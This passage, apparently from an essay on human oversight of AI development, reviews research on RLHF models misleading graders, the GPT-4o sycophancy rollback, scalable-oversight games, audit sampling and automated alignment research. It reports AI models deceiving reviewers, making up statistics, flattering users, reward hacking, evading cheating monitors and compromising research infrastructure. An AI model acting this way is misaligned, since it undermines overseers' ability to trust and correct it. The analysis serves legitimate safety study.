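Worse, a model may learn to hide its mistakes from the people who grade it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and asked them to judge answers from before and after RLHF without saying which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer, while the students had ten and could write and run their own tests.

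After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the answers were hardly more correct.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
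| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The trained reading model made up statistics and consistently defended one option, whereas the original model sometimes started by defending one and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the simple tests people tend to write.

The reviewers worked under difficult conditions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Even before training, readers chose wrongly between two options more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the programming task, the reward came from passing the two simplest tests, not from people. The researchers chose those tests to imitate how their evaluators worked. When Wen's team rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining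 mistakes misled people far less often.

The results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They fixed the bugs in one experiment, the only one they re-ran, and found no evidence for the original claim. A LessWrong commenter reports that Wen defends the set-up as realistic, but the commenter disagrees. Until someone repeats the other experiments, the figures in the table are poor estimates of what ordinary training does to people's judgment. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in practice.

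### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

A much larger test of human feedback took place by accident in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost any idea, encouraged impulsive decisions and validated people's doubts and anger. OpenAI gave its account of how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

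The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before release, the model did well on automatic evaluations, although none of them tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

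The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the reversal followed widespread complaints, including some that the model had supported outright delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

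This case can be used to argue both for and against removing people from the loop. Users' ratings helped cause the fault, and their approval in the trial helped get the model released. However, automatic evaluations missed the fault, testers sensed it, and complaints preceded the model's withdrawal.

Both are right, because the people were doing different jobs. A thumbs-up is a quick reaction to one answer. The testers knew what OpenAI was aiming for and had spent a long time with the model, and the public saw its behaviour build up over many conversations. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *RLHS* (2025) makes a similar case from experiments, finding that grades based on what people expect to happen encourage reward hacking. It proposes collecting grades after showing people the likely consequences. Its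 feedback came partly from language models standing in for people, so it's weaker evidence about human graders than it might seem.

The testers also had no power to stop the launch. In the terms used in the first section, verification partly worked but oversight failed. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight.

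### When a person and an AI decide together

These cases concern people who judge alone, but many proposals would have a person decide with an AI's advice, to combine the strengths of both. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

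What mattered most was which one was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
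| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the person and the AI made unrelated errors, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the hotel reviews, so choosing well between them could have improved accuracy a lot. But the participants too often overruled the AI when it was right or deferred to it when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the AI.

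The pattern has persisted with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, examined 420 papers on generative AI. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of the two alone. Results were better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though the researchers treat that finding as exploratory. The study is itself an example of people working on the loop, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The researchers warn that these audits were small.

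This is the strongest point for removal in this section, because the number of tasks on which AI does better alone will presumably keep growing. However, about 85% of the results in the 2024 analysis came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. None of the results concern training a model, and they measure task performance rather than anyone's ability to stop or redirect the system. In more than 95% of the systems, people had the final say, so they could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A reviewer who can only block changes, as the second section suggested, can at worst reject an improvement.

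### More output than people can read

Even a good reviewer needs time to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The company reached its target in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

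Their number grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from 19% to 84%.

The percentages understate the change, because the total was growing at the same time. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310:

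| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, while the number that nobody looked at rose ninefold. Approvals without comment stayed at around half of all pull requests, so their number roughly tripled.

The researchers see no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. A supporter of removing human oversight could fairly ask what the missing reviews had been contributing. But the researchers point out that their measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Engineers undo a change when they notice that it causes trouble. They would have had no such reason to undo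 the Hyperagents instruction to skip a security check, because the code worked.

This is one company, chosen partly because conditions there were unusually good for AI, and it was writing business software rather than training models. But a developer whose staff review AI-written training code has the same problem. If output doubles again and the number of reviewers doesn't, the developer has to let reviewers skim, leave more changes unread or slow down.

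In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that academic reviewers long treated clear, thorough prose as a sign of careful work, which was reasonable when good prose took effort to produce. AI can now produce it with almost no effort, so he recommends that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. People checking an AI's research reports likewise can no longer use polish to decide which ones deserve a closer look.

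### Checking a more capable system

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer may not understand what a much more capable system has done. Researchers call the attempt to supervise such systems "scalable oversight". In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how fast this supervision gets harder.

They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". They rated each model in each role with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where the Guard's chance of winning is

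$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in eleven. But these ratings measure skill at the particular game, which may rise faster or slower than a model's general ability. Engels and colleagues plotted game skill against general ability, which they measured with a public chatbot ranking, and fitted lines to the results. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above its overseer in general ability.

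| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than it is, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. All four estimates also assume the best available strategy, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and that model then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every one has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each have only a 51% chance overall.

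The estimates also assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested, that one step's failure doesn't make another more likely, and that a model that passes inspection is trustworthy. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to misbehave, and a model pretending to escape may act differently from one that is trying to. The overseers were all AI models too, so the percentages don't apply directly to people.

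The slopes of the lines are more informative. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at fooling one, so oversight improved as models did. In Backdoor Code, the attackers improved faster than the inspectors, but mainly because stronger models more often wrote a flawed program that worked as planned. They didn't hide the flaws any better. Human ability doesn't rise with each generation of AI, so the line for human Guards is flat unless better tools make up the difference.

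That counts against relying on unaided reviewers, but it doesn't favour a closed loop, because a fixed automatic judge falls behind in the same way. A judge that improves along with the system keeps up because it is the same kind of model, but it then shares the system's errors, as in self-grading.

### What would take the reviewer's place

People are therefore inconsistent, partial to flattery, short of time and likely to be outmatched. Removing them without a replacement doesn't improve the checking. Replacing them makes a loop more accurate only if the replacement makes fewer serious mistakes, or makes different ones that somebody can detect and correct.

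For some tasks, an automated check can do better than a human checker. In Wen's study, programmers approved nearly half of the wrong programs that the model wrote after training, while the full set of tests would have rejected them all. But people wrote those tests, so the automated check still relies on human judgment, exercised carefully and without a time limit.

Where no such tests exist, a language model usually replaces them. If it learned from human comparisons, it may have picked up the preference for agreement, which it will then apply to every answer. Peer review of scientific papers suggests that an AI reviewer can still be useful. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same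 criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI.

If two experts rarely raise the same point, each is probably missing a lot. That is a fair criticism of human review, but it also means a second person adds far more than a second AI does. The study recommends adding AI reviewers to a human panel rather than replacing the panel with them. People at the AAAI conference, which tried AI reviews in its 2026 round, had a similar impression. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, and 49.4% thought they overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

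The evidence against human reviewers also suggests ways to improve their judgments, which a developer could try before removing anyone. Reviewers can judge fewer answers and spend more time on each, or judge answers after the consequences are visible. Developers can drop reviewers who contradict themselves, provided they check that this doesn't also drop a minority view. They can also have reviewers practice on examples with known faults, then tell them which faults they missed.

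Choosing which labels people check also helps. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method in which an AI labels all the comparisons and people correct a selected 6% or 7% of them. Models trained on the result beat models trained entirely on human labels or entirely on AI labels, as well as models for which people had labelled the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. An AI judge picked the winners, so the margins deserve some caution.

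Tools can also narrow the capability gap. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several proposals, including having two models debate and having a model criticise its own answer to help the person checking it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in which people who could question an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than they did unaided, and better than the assistant did alone. Such a result is uncommon, judging by Vaccaro's average, so it can't be taken for granted with a stronger model, particularly one that has learned to sound convincing. A developer can measure how much a tool helps by planting known faults in the work and counting how many its reviewers catch with and without it.

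## Where in the loop does human checking still make a difference?

A developer with too few good reviewers has to choose where to use them. Reviewers can grade answers, audit the automatic grader, set the goals, approve releases or stop a training run. Each of these jobs can be at least partly automated, but the drawbacks differ.

| Job | What an automatic replacement does well | What the developer loses |
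|---|---|---|
| Grading answers | Marks millions of answers, often more accurately than people where a test or proof exists | The chance that a reader notices a problem nobody was looking for |
| Auditing the grader | Compares graders and flags odd scores | A check that may not share the grader's mistakes |
| Setting goals | Tries many methods for reaching a stated goal | A judgement about whether the goal is still the right one |
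| Approving releases | Compares a new version with the old one on fixed tests | Someone who can weigh risks outside the tests |
| Stopping a run | Halts at once when a chosen measure crosses a limit | The power to stop for a reason nobody foresaw |

### Grading and auditing

Grading is the easiest job for humans to give up when a good test exists. But a human reader sometimes notices things the test doesn't measure, such as the disturbing passages in Absolute Zero's reasoning. Auditing a random sample of the graded items keeps some of that benefit, because people still read those items and check the grader's decisions.

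Suppose a share p of the items contain a fault, and the reviewer recognises a share d of the faulty items they read. The chance that an audit of n random items finds the fault at least once is

$$1-(1-dp)^n$$

| Items with the fault | Chance that 300 items include a case | Chance of finding it if the reviewer recognises half the cases | Items needed for a 95% chance of including a case |
|---|---|---|---|
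| 1% | 95% | 78% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 1% | 30,000 |

An audit of 300 items can miss rare faults, though it usually catches common ones. If the audit finds no cases of a fault, the fault probably affects fewer than 1% of items. But a fault in 0.1% of a million training answers still means a thousand bad examples, and each audit has only a 26% chance of catching at least one. With one audit per round, auditors would need about four rounds on average to see the first case, and by then several versions of the model would have trained on the fault.

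Auditors can find more faults by checking items that an automatic monitor has flagged. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of items, and these include 60% of the faulty ones. A fault that affects 0.1% of all items then affects 1.2% of the flagged ones, and a sample of 300 flagged items has a 97% chance of including a case. But if the monitor never flags that kind of fault, an audit of flagged items can't find it. Auditors should therefore still draw part of their sample at random from all items, particularly if the monitor and the grader are the same model.

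### Research on goals that people set

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme tested how much research AI can do once people have defined the goal. The first, from April 2026, concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than they are. The researchers measured the share of the performance gap that the training recovered:

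$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels}-\text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model got 60% of questions right and the strong one could reach 80% with correct labels, a result of 64.6% would score 0.23 and a result of 79.4% would score 0.97.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could share findings and code, then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which they hadn't used to develop it. But when the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained only half a point, too little to distinguish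 from chance.

People did much of the work that made these scores meaningful. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes how Wen, Qiu and colleagues built the test sets, removed patterns that would give answers away and kept the correct labels out of the agents' reach. The agents still took shortcuts. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. Another was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, but ran them against tests instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Limiting how often the agents could submit work for scoring suppressed such tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

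*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). For each failure, people chose three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on and kept another hidden. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and trying them on a small model. People also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

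The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. However, the human researchers had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If every score had a random error of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was. Selecting the best score therefore wouldn't explain the 65-point gap, but the agents' chance to keep revising might explain much of it.

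Another experiment came closer to recursive self-improvement. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, to fix all ten failures together. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and both the training and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures, so the experiment doesn't show that one model can make its successor safe in general.

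AI also did most of the checking for cheating. A copy of Opus 4.8 read each method's code before the agents could run it. Afterwards another monitor flagged suspicious records, and Opus 4.8 confirmed 39 of 1,601 as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Because the same model did the research, approved it and decided whether it had cheated, the 39 would exclude any kind of cheating that Opus 4.8 fails to recognise.

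A person who read 300 randomly chosen records would have had an 81% chance of coming across at least one of the eight attempts to mislead the reviewer. Reading them would have been slow, because the records are so long that even the monitor had to read them in pieces.

### Choosing what to work on

Human direction may no longer help much when agents are working on a problem with a clear score. In April, nine agents did much better when each was given a different starting point, even a vague one, than when they all started in the same place and soon settled on similar ideas. But in August, 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

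Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was the "only meaningful role a human played" in the April study. The August result suggests that AI can already take over part of that role. But Clark leaves out that people also chose the problem, built the test sets, and disqualified the cheats.

Neither study automated the choice of problem. In their survey, Chen and colleagues think no checker can settle this part of goal-setting. Some dangerous habits have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too rare in weaker models to seem worth measuring. Chen, Wen and Kirchner list this lack of benchmarks first among the ways their approach could fail. They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation will have, so that people know what to measure. This could help, but a model trained on past failures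 might miss a new kind.

AI has done much worse on research questions without a ready-made score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

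The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the AI budget unspent.

These projects needed someone to redirect them, and more checking would not have saved them. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. Verification was working, since the reviews raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach. A supervisor who had read one of those reviews on the second day could have told the agent to start again with four days left.

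Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. The graders had also already answered the question in their own way. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way in a run on one of the two questions, so the result probably doesn't depend on one company's model, though newer models may do better.

Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, asked twelve AI models to judge the 1,099 research proposals mentioned in the section on self-grading. On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. When the instructions told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones. An average model would therefore have sorted the proposals like this:

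| Instructions | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Sound share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 641 | 458 | 58% |
| Standard | 588 | 339 | 63% |
| Strict | 232 | 91 | 72% |

The filter hardly helps with the standard instructions. It helps more with the strict ones, but it also rejects nearly two-thirds of the good proposals. GPT-5.4, the best judge under the standard instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones.

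The labels came from conference reviewers who had read the finished papers, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. But when researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, the models still approved 65% of those the researchers considered unsound.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in everyday work over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. These figures suggest that researchers were still steering much of the longer work. They don't show that half the tasks would have failed without people, because an AI classifier assessed the tasks and an intervention might rescue a failing task or just reflect a change of mind.

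OpenAI hopes to reduce this dependence. By March 2028 it wants an automated researcher that could set its own research questions with less human supervision, according to Fortune (2026).

### Approving a release

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a human-on-the-loop system at the food-delivery company Keeta. Keeta's customer-service model trains on its own failures, which an outside AI model finds and helps to correct. Each new version must then pass a release gate before it replaces the old one: a test with simulated customers, a comparison on real customers with GPT-5.4 (the model Keeta's is meant to replace), and finally approval by a person.

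The simulated test produces two percentages. A is the share of cases the model completes correctly, and B is the share in which an inspection finds a serious fault. The new version must score at least as well as the current one on

$$S=\tfrac12\left[A+(100-B)\right]$$

A gate based on the fault rate alone would have approved a worse version, produced in an experiment with another training method. That version had a fault rate of 1.88%, slightly lower than the 1.97% of the version Keeta deployed. But it passed customers to a human in its first reply, which left it few chances to make a mistake. It completed only 15.1% of cases and scored 56.6, compared with 96.1 for the deployed version.

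Over five rounds the model's fault rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, and customers ended up about as satisfied as they were with GPT-5.4. Jiang's team didn't test the loop without human approval, so it's hard to say how much that approval contributed. But the approver still has to judge a trade-off that the formula doesn't settle. The final version completed about 1 percentage point fewer cases than its predecessor and passed because its fault rate fell by about 2 points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much each kind of failure harms customers, and the formula weights them equally.

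The comparison with real customers doesn't seem to have strictly excluded weaker versions. Early versions trailed GPT-5.4 by 3 to 8 points in customer satisfaction, yet they served part of the traffic and became the starting point for the next round. The inspection also depends on an outside AI model, and Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how well its judgments match those of human annotators in the languages the service uses. An audit could usefully measure that agreement.

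A gate at release also comes too late for harm that happens during training, when agents may already be running code and using networks. To address this, a developer could require a safety case before the run starts. In industries such as nuclear power, this is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would have to write down what could go wrong, why the safeguards should be enough and which results would be a reason to stop. A reviewer could then challenge a particular step in the argument or point out a missing risk, which is hard to do with a list of test scores. OpenAI has moved in this direction by requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

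A company that wants to go ahead has an interest in finding its own safety case convincing, so outside review matters. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In a review published in May, METR agreed with the conclusion but called the report's evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but later evidence about the model persuaded it.

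METR objected that a staff survey in the report had too few participants and badly framed questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also noted that the report's argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. By November, Anthropic had declared that it had met its own threshold for such a speed-up.

Outside reviewers can therefore find mistakes in the numbers and gaps in the argument. But METR had no power to block anything, and its review appeared after Anthropic had released the model. METR also relied on Anthropic to share non-public material, as it did for its November assessment of the company's research pace.

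### Stopping a run

The power to stop training matters even if every training example is correct. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure in an incident that also included an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release while it strengthened security and monitoring, as it explained in September.

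Better checking of the training data might not have revealed the problem, because the harm came from what the agents did to other computers. An automatic rule could have stopped the run faster than a person, but only if someone had foreseen this kind of event and written the rule. Stopping a run for an unforeseen reason takes a person who understands what has happened and has the authority to act. In the GPT-4o case, some testers had sensed that something was wrong, but they couldn't stop the launch.

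Restricting work on one model doesn't necessarily slow research overall. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its unreleased model Astra because early evidence suggested that it might be dangerously good at hacking. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

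Moving the work to other models reduced the immediate risk if those models were less dangerous. But a pause meant to give safety research time to catch up would have to limit total computing power, because otherwise researchers could continue much of the same work on another model.

### What the checks cost

At five minutes each, reading 300 items takes one person 25 hours, and reading 3,000 takes 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Human attention is also expensive. In the August study, the agents cost about $4 an hour in AI use, while the researchers received $150.

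Reviewing less often removes most of the delay, as the ten-day example in the second section showed, but it leaves flaws in place for longer. If people review only every twentieth cycle, a flaw can spread for up to 20 cycles before the next review.

Reviewers can also get into the habit of approving. If the last 50 versions were fine, the next one is likely to get less attention. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted to require reviewers to understand what they approve, as Bodkin and colleagues did. In the 2023 talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he proposed that an AI should need human approval for important actions, and might have to teach the person the background and even quiz them. He expected strong pressure to drop the requirement because it would slow things down.

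Planted faults, suggested in the previous section for testing reviewers' tools, can also test a gate. If reviewers approve a version that the developer knows is bad, their approval of other versions is little evidence that those versions are good.

Competition makes these drawbacks harder to accept, and the advantage of skipping review grows as AI speeds up the rest of the work. Requiring every developer to carry out the review would remove that advantage. OpenAI supports a milder rule that would require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. This could help outsiders see how fast each company was moving, but a company could comply and still skip the review.
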